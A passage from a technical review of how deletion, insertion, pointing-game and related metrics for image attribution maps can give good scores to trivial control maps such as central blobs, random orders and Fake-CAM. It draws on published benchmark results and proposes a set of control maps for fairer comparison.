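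Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, use a similar idea to search for the best order of an image's regions. They treat the image as a set of semantic blocks and expect the first region shown from each block to provide most of the gain, and later regions from the same block to add little. If a large object covers the midpoint in almost every image, a central map starts well on insertion but may then take many steps to restore more of an object that is already partly visible.

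Parts of an image can also matter only in combination. In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) measured how strongly a classifier's output depends on the visibility of single patches and of pairs of patches. In a picture of a puma, the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead, had a value of 8.2, while the interaction between the whiskers on the two sides of the face had a value of 9.2. They chose this picture to illustrate the point and note that not all images show significant interactions.

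Saturation and interaction can affect the two scores in opposite ways. As another illustration, let an object cover a 2 × 2 block of the nine patches, with the four possible positions equally likely. Every such block includes the central patch. The scores then depend on how the classifier combines the four object patches:

| Rule for the output | Insertion: central | Insertion: random | Insertion: perfect | Deletion: central | Deletion: random | Deletion: perfect |
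|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each object patch adds 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Any one object patch is enough | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| All four object patches are needed | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

If any one patch is enough, restoring the centre immediately brings the output to 1, so the central map's insertion score is perfect. Its deletion score is poor because the output stays at 1 until the object's corner patch is also removed. If all four patches are needed, removing the centre leaves too little evidence in every image, so the deletion score is perfect, but the insertion score is barely better than that of a random order. A central map can therefore match a perfect map on one of the two scores without locating the object in any image.

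Published scores show that real networks are far from additive. For an additive classifier, any map's insertion and deletion scores add up to the output on the intact image plus the output on the blank one. Novello and colleagues scored twelve methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, with black as the replacement value in both tests. On a ResNet-50, the two scores added up to 0.668 for RISE but only 0.491 for Sobol, which also masks patches at random. The reported standard errors, about 0.01 or less, are too small to explain the gap. The additive formula explains well why position earns credit, but it cannot predict how much a central map will earn on a particular network.

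### Compact discs and scattered pixels

In the additive case, only the ranks affect the score, regardless of whether the top-ranked pixels are next to each other. Adjacency has a large effect for a convolutional network, because the first layer computes its values from small windows of neighbouring pixels.

When an insertion test on a 224 × 224 image has restored 10% of the pixels, those chosen by a central map form a disc with a radius of about 40 pixels, which contains about 4,700 complete 3 × 3 windows. If the pixels are restored in random order, the chance that all nine pixels of a given window are visible is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, so the image will almost certainly contain no complete window. Even with half of the pixels restored, a random order leaves only about 100 complete windows out of more than 49,000. The disc therefore preserves edges and textures from the original picture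 that are mostly lost when the visible pixels are scattered.

Deletion is less clear-cut, since scattered changes can also destroy a prediction. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, show a photograph that a classifier confidently recognises as a tabby cat until they apply a mask so faint that a person can hardly see it. The mask adds misleading patterns and reveals little about where the cat is. Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, search for the mask that lowers the class score the most, and they penalise differences between neighbouring mask values partly to avoid such solutions. A scattered map may therefore get a good deletion score by damaging the whole image, even if it does not locate the evidence.

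The scores in Novello and colleagues' comparison mostly fit this account. Four methods based on pixel-level gradients scored between 0.357 and 0.386 on insertion for the ResNet-50, far below Grad-CAM++ (0.497) and RISE (0.554), which both produce smooth maps. The gap was much smaller on deletion, where the gradient methods scored 0.127 to 0.158, Grad-CAM++ 0.124 and RISE 0.114. But VarGrad, which also uses pixel-level gradients, scored 0.527 on insertion, and Sobol, which uses coarse patches, scored only 0.370. The methods differ in much more than smoothness, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect.

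### Sharp maps and spread-out maps

Even among smooth maps, the two tests seem to reward different shapes. Novello and colleagues proposed an attribution method that divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid, masks random sets of patches, and uses the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) to measure the statistical dependence between each patch's visibility and the output. On the ResNet-50, the more thorough version of the method had the best deletion score, at 0.105 against 0.114 for RISE, but RISE did better on insertion, at 0.554 against 0.481.

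One proposed explanation for the difference between RISE and HSIC scores is the shape of their maps. A deletion score improves if the probability falls quickly, which favours a map that picks out a small critical region. An insertion test starts from a blank image, and a more spread-out map also brings in secondary evidence from the surroundings. RISE maps are visibly more spread out than HSIC maps.

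To check this, they varied the grid size in their own method and scored the maps with MobileNetV2 on 1,000 ImageNet images, averaging over 27 runs. A finer grid gives a sharper map. Going from a 6 × 6 to a 10 × 10 grid improved deletion from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened insertion from 0.402 to 0.340. This is better evidence than the comparison with RISE, since the attribution method stays the same. It is not conclusive, because a finer grid has more patches to estimate, which tends to make the maps noisier. Noise could account for the worse insertion score, but it would not obviously improve deletion.

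Only the order of the pixels counts in these tests, so a map is "spread out" if its top-ranked pixels form a broad connected area rather than a few tight spots. By that standard, a central map is as spread out as a map can be at every stage of the test, so this finding suggests that its shape helps it more on insertion than on deletion.

*EvalAttAI* (2023) cites earlier reports that methods with good deletion scores tend to have poor insertion scores, and vice versa, and takes this as a sign that the tests may not measure faithfulness. This conflict could not occur with an additive classifier, where a higher insertion score always means a lower, and therefore better, deletion score. With a real network, the map's shape alone can cause it. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the rankings are also highly sensitive to the replacement value.

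### Separating position from shape

A central map starts in the middle of the image and keeps its pixels together, while a random pixel order does neither. Either difference could explain a better score. Placing the same blob off-centre and scoring it again can separate the two. If the off-centre blob does as well as the central one, the advantage comes from compactness. If it does no better than a random order, the advantage comes from position.

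In practice, an off-centre blob is a less clean control than it seems. The nine-patch illustration shows why. It is additive, so shape earns nothing, and any gain over a random order must come from position:

| Patches ranked by distance from | Insertion |
|---|---|
| the centre | 0.716 |
| the middle of one side | 0.627 |
| a corner | 0.589 |
| (random order) | 0.556 |

The off-centre blobs still beat a random order, because a region that grows outwards from a corner reaches the middle before the far side. Their score averages 0.608 over the eight off-centre positions. Shape does not affect the score in this case, so it does not explain the difference between 0.608 and 0.556.

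The blob also changes shape once it reaches the border. On a 224 × 224 image, a disc centred a quarter of the way in from the top and the left reaches the border when it covers 20% of the pixels, while a central disc doesn't reach it until it covers 79%.

A better control moves the ranking to every possible position and lets whatever leaves the image on one side re-enter on the other. Averaged over all positions, every location then has the same rank, so for an additive classifier the position part of the gain is exactly zero. With a real network, the comparison splits into two steps:

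central − random pixels = (central − average over all positions) + (average over all positions − random pixels)

The first bracket estimates the reward for position and the second the reward for shape. The split is approximate because a blob that wraps round the border breaks into two or more pieces and becomes less compact. This would make the estimated reward for shape slightly too small and the estimated reward for position slightly too large.

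Published comparisons do not always allow this separation. Dabkowski and Gal scored saliency maps by cropping the image to the smallest rectangle that contains the whole salient region, enlarging the crop and running the classifier on it. Their score is

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

where a is the crop's share of the image area and p is the class probability for the crop, so lower is better. A box in the centre of the image scored 0.645, against 0.318 for the maps of their own method. They list no box of the same size elsewhere in the image, so it is impossible to tell how much the centre box owed to its position and how much to being a reasonable size for a crop.

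### Methods optimised on the scores

Some attribution methods search directly for maps with good deletion and insertion scores. Their risk of falling back on a central map depends on when they run the classifier. Qi and colleagues optimise a separate mask for each image, usually in 10 to 20 iterations, and Gu and colleagues search for a good order of each image's regions. Both methods query the classifier about the image they are explaining, so they can find evidence in an unusual place. Their maps may still score well because of quirks in the tests, but the search does not particularly favour the same map for every image.

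A learned explainer is a second network, trained on many images to produce a map in a single pass. Dabkowski and Gal trained an early one, with an objective that rewards a small, smooth mask, a high class probability when only the masked region is kept, and a low one when that region is removed. The explainer receives the image and the name of a class. When the training always supplied the correct class, the explainer learned to ignore the class and mask the dominant object. To prevent this, Dabkowski and Gal supplied a wrong class 30% of the time and then penalised only the size of the mask, which made an empty mask the best response. The shortcut depended on the image, unlike a central map, but it shows that an explainer can satisfy such an objective without using all the information that a good explanation needs.

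*Learn to Rank* makes deletion and insertion themselves the training objective:

loss = deletion − insertion

Training relies on how small changes in the map affect the loss, but a small change in a pixel's value usually leaves the sorted order, and so the loss, unchanged. *Learn to Rank* therefore replaces the sorting with a smooth approximation, in which a region can be partly in one position in the order and partly in another. The regions are the cells of a grid whose size varies at random from 7 × 7 to 28 × 28 and whose location also shifts, so that the explainer cannot exploit single pixels or one particular grid. A small extra term penalises isolated peaks.

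On ImageNet with the transformer ViT-B/16, the explainer scored 0.138 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion, averaged over three replacement values. TIS, the strongest competitor that does not optimise these scores, scored 0.142 and 0.638. Three optional refinement steps, which run the classifier to adjust the explainer to each image, improved the explainer's scores to 0.122 and 0.649.

Since a method trained on a score can be expected to do well on it, *Learn to Rank* reports further checks. They include the classifier's accuracy as regions are removed, two measures of how its confidence changes when the map dims the background, a score that uses the map's values as well as their order, and ROAD, a removal test with a less conspicuous replacement. Another check compares the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The explainer did well on most of these. But several of these checks also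 remove pixels in order of rank, and the outlines come from ImageNet pictures, so a central map could earn some credit on them for the same reasons as before. The comparison tables show that the explainer compares well with eight other attribution methods for the ViT classifiers and five for a convolutional one. They include no central or random map, so they don't show how much of the explainer's score a fixed map would have earned.

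For an additive classifier, the loss equals 1 − 2 × insertion, so training favours the ranking with the highest average insertion score given the information the explainer can extract from the image. That ranking sorts locations by their expected importance. If the explainer can extract no information about where the evidence is, the expected importance is the mean importance map. In the nine-patch illustration, the best ranking under this uncertainty is the central order, and a fixed central map already achieves 36% of the possible reduction in the loss. Falling back on the central order minimises the expected loss in this case, so it can happen without a fault in the training.

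How far this happens in practice is an open question. The published example maps closely follow the outlines of objects, so this explainer is clearly not producing one central blob for every image. Its image features come from a large pretrained network that can locate objects well, so it would more plausibly fall back on highlighting the part of an object that usually matters for its class, wherever the object is. Such a map would score better than a central one and would be just as uninformative about a classifier that relied on something unusual.

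*Learn to Rank* tested an explainer trained for ViT-B/32 on ViT-B/16. The difference between its insertion and deletion scores was 0.650, only 9% below the 0.715 of an explainer trained for ViT-B/16 itself. *Learn to Rank* presents this as robust transfer, which is plausible, since two good classifiers of similar design probably rely on much the same evidence. But the result would look the same if the maps depended only weakly on the classifier.

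In the other, more direct check, the researchers fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on pictures in which every pair of sunglasses appeared with a small white circle, and the classifier's accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. They then applied the explainer they had trained for the original classifier. Without refinement, it highlighted the features that normally identify sunglasses and missed the circle, because in a single pass it never runs the classifier it is explaining. As the refinement steps added the new classifier's responses to the calculation, the map shifted towards the circle.

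## What central maps have scored in published tests

Stassin and colleagues (2023) ran a deletion test on a central map, as did Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*. Neither group ran the standard insertion test. Older papers report more scores for localisation, where researchers have long used the image centre as a baseline, but those scores reflect where objects are, not what a classifier used.

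### Fourteen metrics and three control maps

Stassin and colleagues wanted to compare metrics, not attribution methods, so they scored maps that cannot be good explanations and checked whether each metric ranked them low. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, the published version of the study, reports tests on 2,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set and the first 2,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. A ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 classified the ImageNet images, and another ResNet-50 classified the CIFAR-10 images.

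Stassin and colleagues computed saliency maps for each image with nine methods. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation use pixel-level gradients, while Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, Layer-CAM, Poly-CAM and CAMERAS use a network's feature maps. The ninth method was RISE. For each image, the team ranked these nine maps and the three control maps (noise, edges and the centred Gaussian) on each of 14 metrics, then averaged the ranks.

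| Family | Metrics | What they measure | Result for the centred Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 6 | How the output responds when parts of the image change | No consistent place |
| Robustness | 3 | How much the map changes when the image changes slightly | Best on Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity |
| Complexity | 3 | How concentrated the map is | Consistently poor |
| Randomisation | 2 | How much the map changes with the network's weights or the class | Poor |

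Three of these results are expected. A map that never changes is perfectly robust, a wide bump is not concentrated, and a map that is the same for every network and class should do badly when the network or class changes. The only problem is with the faithfulness metrics, the family that includes deletion, none of which ranked all three control maps low throughout.

On a metric called Monotonicity Arya, the Gaussian ranked best or worst depending on the dataset. This metric restores pixels from the least to the most important and reports, as a percentage, how consistently the class probability rises. It resembles the insertion test, but it restores pixels in the opposite order and doesn't measure an area under a curve, so ranking best on it doesn't imply a good insertion score. If a tiny rise counts as much as a large one, the result depends heavily on small fluctuations, which may be why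 the Gaussian ranked at both extremes.

The study tests deletion under the name pixel flipping. For this metric, Stassin and colleagues comment on the random map, which ranked well with a ResNet-50, but not on the Gaussian. They plot the average ranks without listing them, so the study gives no firm figure for how a central map does on deletion. Their general finding doesn't show this either, because a metric fails their check if it ranks any one of the control maps well. The random map alone was enough for deletion to fail, so the finding would hold even if the Gaussian had ranked last on deletion throughout.

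Besides the random map's success, Stassin and colleagues found that gradient-based methods, whose maps consist of fine scattered detail, beat the other methods most of the time. A central map's compact disc is therefore probably a handicap on deletion, whatever the map gains from its position. Stassin and colleagues suggest using these metrics only to compare methods with similar maps.

Stassin and colleagues give the Gaussian's covariance as the identity matrix but state no unit, so its width needs checking. If the unit were one pixel, the rounding problem mentioned earlier would have left almost the whole map at zero. The complexity results suggest the Gaussian was wider than that, because it ranked poorly on concentration, and a spike a few pixels wide would be about as concentrated as a map can be. Stassin and colleagues also describe it as a large map.

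The faithfulness ranks are unstable in other ways. With VGG-16, all the maps had very similar average ranks. Changing the replacement value from black to white, random or uniform values reordered the methods. For pixel flipping, the agreement between the rankings from two replacement values (Kendall's τ) was sometimes below 0.2. At a τ of 0.2, 60% of the pairs of methods keep their order, compared with 50% by chance. Deleting patches of 14 × 14 pixels gave much more stable rankings, with τ always above 0.85.

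### A deletion score for a central map

Xu-Darme and colleagues published a score for a central map they call CB-CAM, for center-biased CAM. They made it by taking a 7 × 7 grid with a one in the middle cell and zeros elsewhere and enlarging it to the size of the image. They meant it as a comparison for tests of plausibility, which is how well a map matches what people expect, but they also ran it through their other tests, including deletion.

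The classifier was a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Salicon, a dataset that records where people look in each picture. The maps were scored on 50 Salicon test images by replacing pixels with black until half of the picture was gone, because pictures with more missing look too unlike real ones. The scores are not on the zero-to-one scale of a probability, so they can be compared only with each other. The last column gives the correlation between each map and the places people looked at.

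| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3.81 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.23 | 0.19 |
| Plain gradient | 5.84 | 0.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 6.09 | 0.24 |
| ML-FEM | 13.07 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 13.94 | 0.28 |
| FEM | 14.24 | 0.31 |
| Central map | 15.88 | 0.35 |

The central map scored below all seven real methods, but close to the lower-scoring group of three. These three, Grad-CAM, FEM and ML-FEM, work from a network's feature maps and produce smooth blobs. The other four work on single pixels and produce fine-grained maps. The central map was 1.9 points behind Grad-CAM, which was 7.9 points behind the worst of the four pixel methods. So on these images, the deletion score separated fine-grained maps from blobs about four times as widely as it separated Grad-CAM's blob, which depends on the classifier, from the central map, which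 doesn't.

Even the gap of 1.9 is uncertain, because scores varied widely between images. The standard deviation was 8.5 for the central map and 7.4 for Grad-CAM, so with 50 images each average has a standard error of more than 1. Both maps were tested on the same images, so an image-by-image comparison might show a reliable difference that the published averages don't.

CB-CAM is also only partly a central map in the sense used here. Ordinary bilinear enlargement spreads its single filled cell over roughly a tenth of the picture and leaves every other pixel at exactly zero. The test removes pixels until half of the picture is gone, so after the first tenth, the order of removal depends on how the sorting routine breaks ties. A map that ranked all pixels by distance from the centre would probably have scored better, if importance falls off with distance on these images as it seems to elsewhere.

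The comparison included no random map or off-centre blob, so it is impossible to separate the effects of position and shape on the central map's score. Random maps did so well in Stassin and colleagues' tests that a scattered random order might well have beaten both the central map and Grad-CAM. Even so, the central map's closeness in score to Grad-CAM would still be a problem for Grad-CAM, since the two maps have similar shapes.

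On gaze, the central map did better than five of the seven real methods. People tend to look at the middle of a picture, so this is unsurprising, but it means that a central map can look plausible to a person and score close to Grad-CAM on deletion at the same time. (On a second measure of agreement with gaze, the central map scored 0.33, below all seven.)

Both studies used convolutional networks designed in the mid-2010s, and Stassin and colleagues list vision transformers as future work. A deletion test runs the classifier at every step, and a transformer handles a black disc in the middle of a picture differently from a convolutional network. The central map's score and the gap between it and Grad-CAM's score therefore may not hold for current models.

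### A map of fine detail on both tests

For insertion, the closest thing to a measurement of a central map comes from a different control map. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) compared its own attribution method with nine others on 5,000 ImageNet validation images. It also included a map of how far each pixel differs from a blurred copy of the image, which is high wherever the image has fine detail. Unlike a central map, this map depends on the image, but it is also computed without using the classifier.

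| Map | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Selective NormGrad | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Difference from blurred copy | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| NormGrad | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Deconvolution | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Plain gradient | 0.19 | 0.51 |

The control map beat the plain gradient and deconvolution on both tests. It matched guided backpropagation on deletion and beat it on insertion. Part of its insertion score probably comes from the test itself, which starts from a blurred image. The control map gives the highest ranks to the pixels that blurring changed most, so the first insertion steps restore as much lost detail as possible. That can't explain the deletion score, because Elliott and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with mid-grey. It seems more likely that the map did well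 on deletion because the photographers had focused on the subject and left the background smooth, so fine detail tended to coincide with the subject.

This result makes it plausible that a map can score fairly well on both tests without access to the classifier, but the insertion score for a central map is still missing. Elliott and colleagues used the centre of the image as a comparison in the same paper, but only in the pointing game.

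### Centre boxes

Dabkowski and Gal used a third kind of perturbation test, which scores a crop by adding the logarithm of its area to the classifier's loss on it. Their centre box covers half of the image area. They also scored every box on localisation, counting a success if its overlap with an annotated box is more than half of the area the two cover together. The classifier was GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014.

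| Box | Crop score (lower is better) | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn by annotators | 0.284 | 0% |
| Their own method | 0.318 | 36.9% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.415 | 39.0% |
| Gradient | 0.451 | 41.7% |
| Centre box | 0.645 | 46.3% |
| Whole image | 1.366 | 59.7% |

All three real methods beat the centre box on the crop score. For the whole image the area term is zero, so its score of 1.366 is the classifier's average loss (minus the logarithm of the class probability). For the centre box the area term is log 0.5 = −0.693, which leaves a loss of 0.645 + 0.693 = 1.338. The classifier did very slightly better on the middle half of the picture than on all of it, so on average enlarging the middle made up for anything lost by removing the outer half. Even without an off-centre box for comparison, this is a direct sign that the evidence in ImageNet pictures lies near the middle.

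The localisation errors also indicate how large the objects are. A box round the whole image succeeds only if the object's own box fills more than half of the picture, so the 59.7% error means that this happens in about 40% of cases. A centre box of half the area succeeded 53.7% of the time. If the object's box is centred and has the same proportions, it can fill anything from just over a quarter of the picture to just under all of it and still count as a success.

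The centre box had a lower error than two saliency methods in the same comparison. Class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM, had an error of 48.1%, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, had 57.8%. The centre box's error was 3 points higher than that of an earlier method that optimises a separate mask for each image.

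Elliott and colleagues ran a similar test two years later on the first 2,000 ImageNet validation images, but didn't include a centre box. Even with the best of three ways of turning each map into a box, seven of the ten existing methods had errors of 47% or more, including Grad-CAM and RISE at 48%. A centre box doesn't depend on the network, so its 46.3% error in the earlier test suggests it would have ranked roughly in the middle of the table. The comparison is inexact because the two papers used different sets of images, and a difference of one or two points means little with 2,000 images.

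Small leads over the centre in box tests are also hard to trust because they can depend on the choice of cut-off. A box is made from the part of the saliency map above the cut-off, so the cut-off determines the box's size. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) re-examined methods that learn to locate objects from image labels alone. Papers had reported steady progress on ImageNet, from 43.6% to 48.7% on a measure that requires both the right class and a good box. But some used a fixed cut-off of 0.2 or 0.15, and others searched for the one that worked best.

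Choe and colleagues tuned every method on the same small set of annotated images and used the best cut-off for each method's maps. The five most recent methods then showed no major improvement over CAM, so several points of apparent progress came from tuning and not from better maps. Dabkowski and Gal's centre box was fixed at half the picture. Tuning its size as well would make the comparison fairer. This could only help the box, and might close some of the 5 to 9 point gap between it and the three real methods in the table.

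Localisation would not test faithfulness even with perfect tuning. Choe and colleagues give the example of duck pictures, in which water can be better evidence for the class than the duck's feet. In that case, no cut-off on a map of the evidence can outline the duck.

### Pointing at the middle

In the pointing game, a map succeeds if its highest point falls on the object, so all central maps, which peak at the centre of the image, get the same score. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) used this test in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* on two datasets of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO. Many of these pictures contain several kinds of object, and each method has to point to each kind in turn. The difficult subset contains cases where the object fills less than a quarter of the picture and an object of another class is also present.

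These accuracies are percentages for a VGG-16. Extremal perturbations, the method Fong and colleagues propose, searches for the region of a given size that best preserves the class score when everything else is blurred.

| Map | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 76.1 | 51.5 | 45.9 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 75.1 | 50.8 | 45.3 |
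| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 74.0 | 54.2 | 49.0 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 56.9 | 37.7 | 31.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9 | 53.0 | 39.1 | 31.4 |
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 42.4 | 27.8 | 19.5 |
| Deconvolution | 67.5 | 44.2 | 30.7 | 23.0 |

On all the VOC pictures, pointing at the middle is right 69.6% of the time. The gradient method scored 76.3%, less than 7 points higher, so its score alone could make it seem better at locating the object than it is. On the difficult subset, which has small objects and distractors, the gradient method's lead over the centre grows to 14.5 points, and the lead for extremal perturbations grows from 18.4 to 33.7. (Elliott and colleagues got 77.3% for extremal perturbations on this subset in their own run, and the same 88.0% overall.) The centre still scores 42.4% on the difficult subset, so choosing such pictures reduces its advantage but does not remove it. On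 COCO, where the objects are smaller, the centre's score drops to 27.8%.

Whether a method beats the centre can also depend on image size. Elliott and colleagues repeated the VOC game after enlarging every picture by half, so that the network made predictions at more positions. The centre's score cannot change with image size and stayed at 69.6%. Deconvolution rose from 67.5% to 75.0%, overtaking the centre, and the gradient method rose from 76.3% to 84.6%, more than doubling its lead.

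Unlike the deletion scores, the centre's score of 69.6% depends only on the photographs in PASCAL VOC and not on a classifier, so it will be the same for any model tested on them. The other rows come from a single network from 2014, so we can't tell from them how far ahead of the centre an attribution method would be on a current transformer.

### Fake-CAM

A different trivial map has drawn attention to a different weakness. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, constructed a map they call Fake-CAM. It equals one everywhere except in the top left cell of the grid, where it is zero. They aimed it at Average Drop, a metric that multiplies the image by the map and measures how much of the class score is lost. For one image the metric is

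100 × max(0, y − o)/y

where y is the class score for the intact image and o is the score for the multiplied one. Lower is better. Fake-CAM leaves the picture almost untouched, so almost nothing is lost. Over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images its Average Drop was 0.15 with VGG-16 and 0.38 with ResNet-50. The best real method, Score-CAM, had 26.13 and 8.61.

Fake-CAM scores well on Average Drop because the metric doesn't penalize a map for how much of the picture it keeps. It would score just as well on a dataset where every subject was in a corner other than the top left. A central map's advantage, by contrast, depends on where the subjects are. Keeping more of the picture doesn't help a map in deletion and insertion tests, because they remove or restore the same number of pixels at each step for every map.

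Poppi and colleagues' own results support this for deletion, where Fake-CAM scored 32.87 with VGG-16 and 38.06 with ResNet-50, against 11.12 and 17.49 for Grad-CAM (in per cent, lower is better). The insertion results, where higher is better, are mixed. Fake-CAM scored well below Grad-CAM with ResNet-50 (38.72 against 48.48) but 16 points above it with VGG-16 (35.70 against 19.56). Nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels are tied, so the sorting routine essentially determined the order in which they were restored, and that order carried no information. The gap with VGG-16 therefore reflects Grad-CAM's low insertion score more than any merit in Fake-CAM.

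Xu-Darme and colleagues tested both trivial maps, Fake-CAM and the central map. Fake-CAM had a perfect Average Drop of 0.00 but the worst deletion score of any map, 24.29. The central map scored close to Grad-CAM on deletion, but its Average Drop (0.45, as a fraction) was worse than every real method's, because multiplying an image by a small central bump turns most of it black.

Poppi and colleagues propose a combined score to rule out maps like Fake-CAM. It is the harmonic mean of 1 minus the Average Drop, 1 minus the map's complexity, and the map's coherency. Complexity is high if the map highlights much of the image. Coherency measures how similar the map stays when the method runs again on the image multiplied by the map. Fake-CAM's complexity is at the maximum, so its combined score is almost zero.

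A small central map would not suffer the same fate. It never changes, so its coherency is exactly 1. CB-CAM's single cell makes up 1/49 of the grid, so its complexity is about 0.02. With the Average Drop of 0.45 from Xu-Darme and colleagues, the combined score would be

3 / (1/1 + 1/0.98 + 1/0.55) ≈ 0.78

which equals the score of Score-CAM, the best method in Poppi and colleagues' ResNet-50 results. The true figure on ImageNet is probably lower. Grad-CAM's Average Drop was 0.33 in their study and only 0.18 in Xu-Darme and colleagues', so the central map's would presumably be higher there too, and at 0.70 the combined score would be 0.56. But two of the three terms are close to ideal for any small map that ignores both the image and the classifier.

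## Comparing a method with control maps

A metric redesigned to exclude one trivial map can give a good score to another, as the combined score of Poppi and colleagues probably would to a small central map. The alternative is to leave the deletion and insertion tests unchanged and use them to score control maps alongside the method. Six controls are useful because each has some properties of a real saliency map and lacks others.

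| Control map | How to make it | What it has in common with the method's map | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw a random value for each pixel or patch | Only the number of pixels | Position, shape, any link to the image or classifier |
| Central | Rank pixels by distance from the centre | A likely position for the subject | Any link to the image or classifier |
| Mean | Average the method's maps over many images | The positions that the method usually ranks highly | Anything particular to the image |
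| Shuffled | Take the method's map for another image | The same positions on average, and the same shapes and texture | A match with the image |
| Edge | Run an edge detector on the image | The image's outlines and fine detail | Any link to the classifier |
| Randomised weights | Run the method on a network with random weights | The image, the method and the network's architecture | What the network learned |

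If the method produces coarse blobs, the random map should be coarse too, or the comparison will mix up the effects of position and compactness. For the mean map, averaging ranks is better than averaging raw values, since a few images with very large values could otherwise dominate. The average should also leave out the image under test. The mean map can reveal positional biases that a central map misses, such as the bias towards the top left that padding causes in some ResNets, but the central map is the same in every study, so results that use it are easier to compare.

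### Why beating a random map says little

Many papers use only the random map as a control. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on 200 images. Grad-CAM scored 0.081 on deletion and 0.888 on insertion, while a random order scored 0.211 and 0.605. The paper concludes that the highlighted region is the evidence the network relies on, because the random order "bounds the performance of an uninformative map". *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) compares each image's score with that of a random map for the same image, and treats a significantly better score as a sign that the method shows the right regions.

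But an uninformative map can score much better than a random one. In the nine-patch illustration, the central map scored 0.716 on insertion and the random map scored 0.556. Testing for significance doesn't solve this problem, because with enough images the central map's lead would be significant too. The published comparison doesn't show whether a central map could account for most of Grad-CAM's lead on the sign-language pictures or very little of it.

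Losing to a random map is hard to interpret too. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, tested Grad-CAM on a network that recognises plant diseases. Grad-CAM beat a random order on insertion (0.932 against 0.902) but lost clearly on deletion (0.356 against 0.225, where lower is better). They attribute the loss to the leaf filling most of the frame, so that plenty of diseased tissue remains after one compact region is removed. That is plausible, but a random order also has an advantage on deletion because scattered gaps damage the whole image. *EvalAttAI* found the same split on 5,000 small CIFAR-10 images with an ordinary ResNet-18. Of six methods, only Grad-CAM was significantly worse than random on deletion, and only Grad-CAM was significantly better than random on insertion.

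The random map's score also depends on the replacement value. In the breast MRI study *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a random map scored 0.355 on deletion with black patches, and six attribution methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358. When the researchers instead excluded the removed patches from the network's attention, the random map scored 0.512 and the six methods scored between 0.336 and 0.447. The methods' lead over random grew from almost nothing to a substantial margin, although their maps were just as faithful as before.

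In the same study, the researchers also averaged each method's maps over the three possible diagnoses, which removed the class-specific information that an explanation needs. Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients across the layers, went from 0.336 to 0.409 on deletion, keeping 0.103 of its 0.176 lead over the random map, or 59%. Grad-CAM kept 21% of its lead. GMAR scored almost the same either way, at 0.445 and 0.444. The averaged versions also used absolute gradients, so the comparison changes two things at once, but it still shows that a map can comfortably beat a random one without being specific to the class.

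### The centre in research on human gaze

Researchers who predict where people look in a picture met this problem earlier. They also call their predictions saliency maps, although the maps describe human viewers and not a classifier, and they score them against fixations, the points where an eye tracker found that people's gaze rested. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, compared eight such scores on 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people. These are three of them:

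| Prediction | AUC | Shuffled AUC | Information gain (bits per fixation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited number of viewers (ceiling) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.50 |
| One viewer | 0.80 | 0.64 | −8.49 |
| Central blob | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Fixation map of another image | 0.68 | 0.50 | −6.90 |
| Same value everywhere | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.24 |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the map gives a higher value to a point where someone looked than to a point chosen from the rest of the picture. A central blob scored 0.78, nearly as high as one person's fixations on the same photograph.

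Shuffled AUC instead draws its comparison points from fixations on other images, which also cluster in the middle. For any map that is the same for every image, the two sets of points then come from the same distribution, so the expected score is 0.5. The central blob fell to 0.51, while the single viewer still scored 0.64.

Information gain keeps the fixations as they are and measures improvement over the central blob directly:

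IG = (1/N) × Σ [log₂(ε + Pᵢ) − log₂(ε + Bᵢ)], summed over the N fixations

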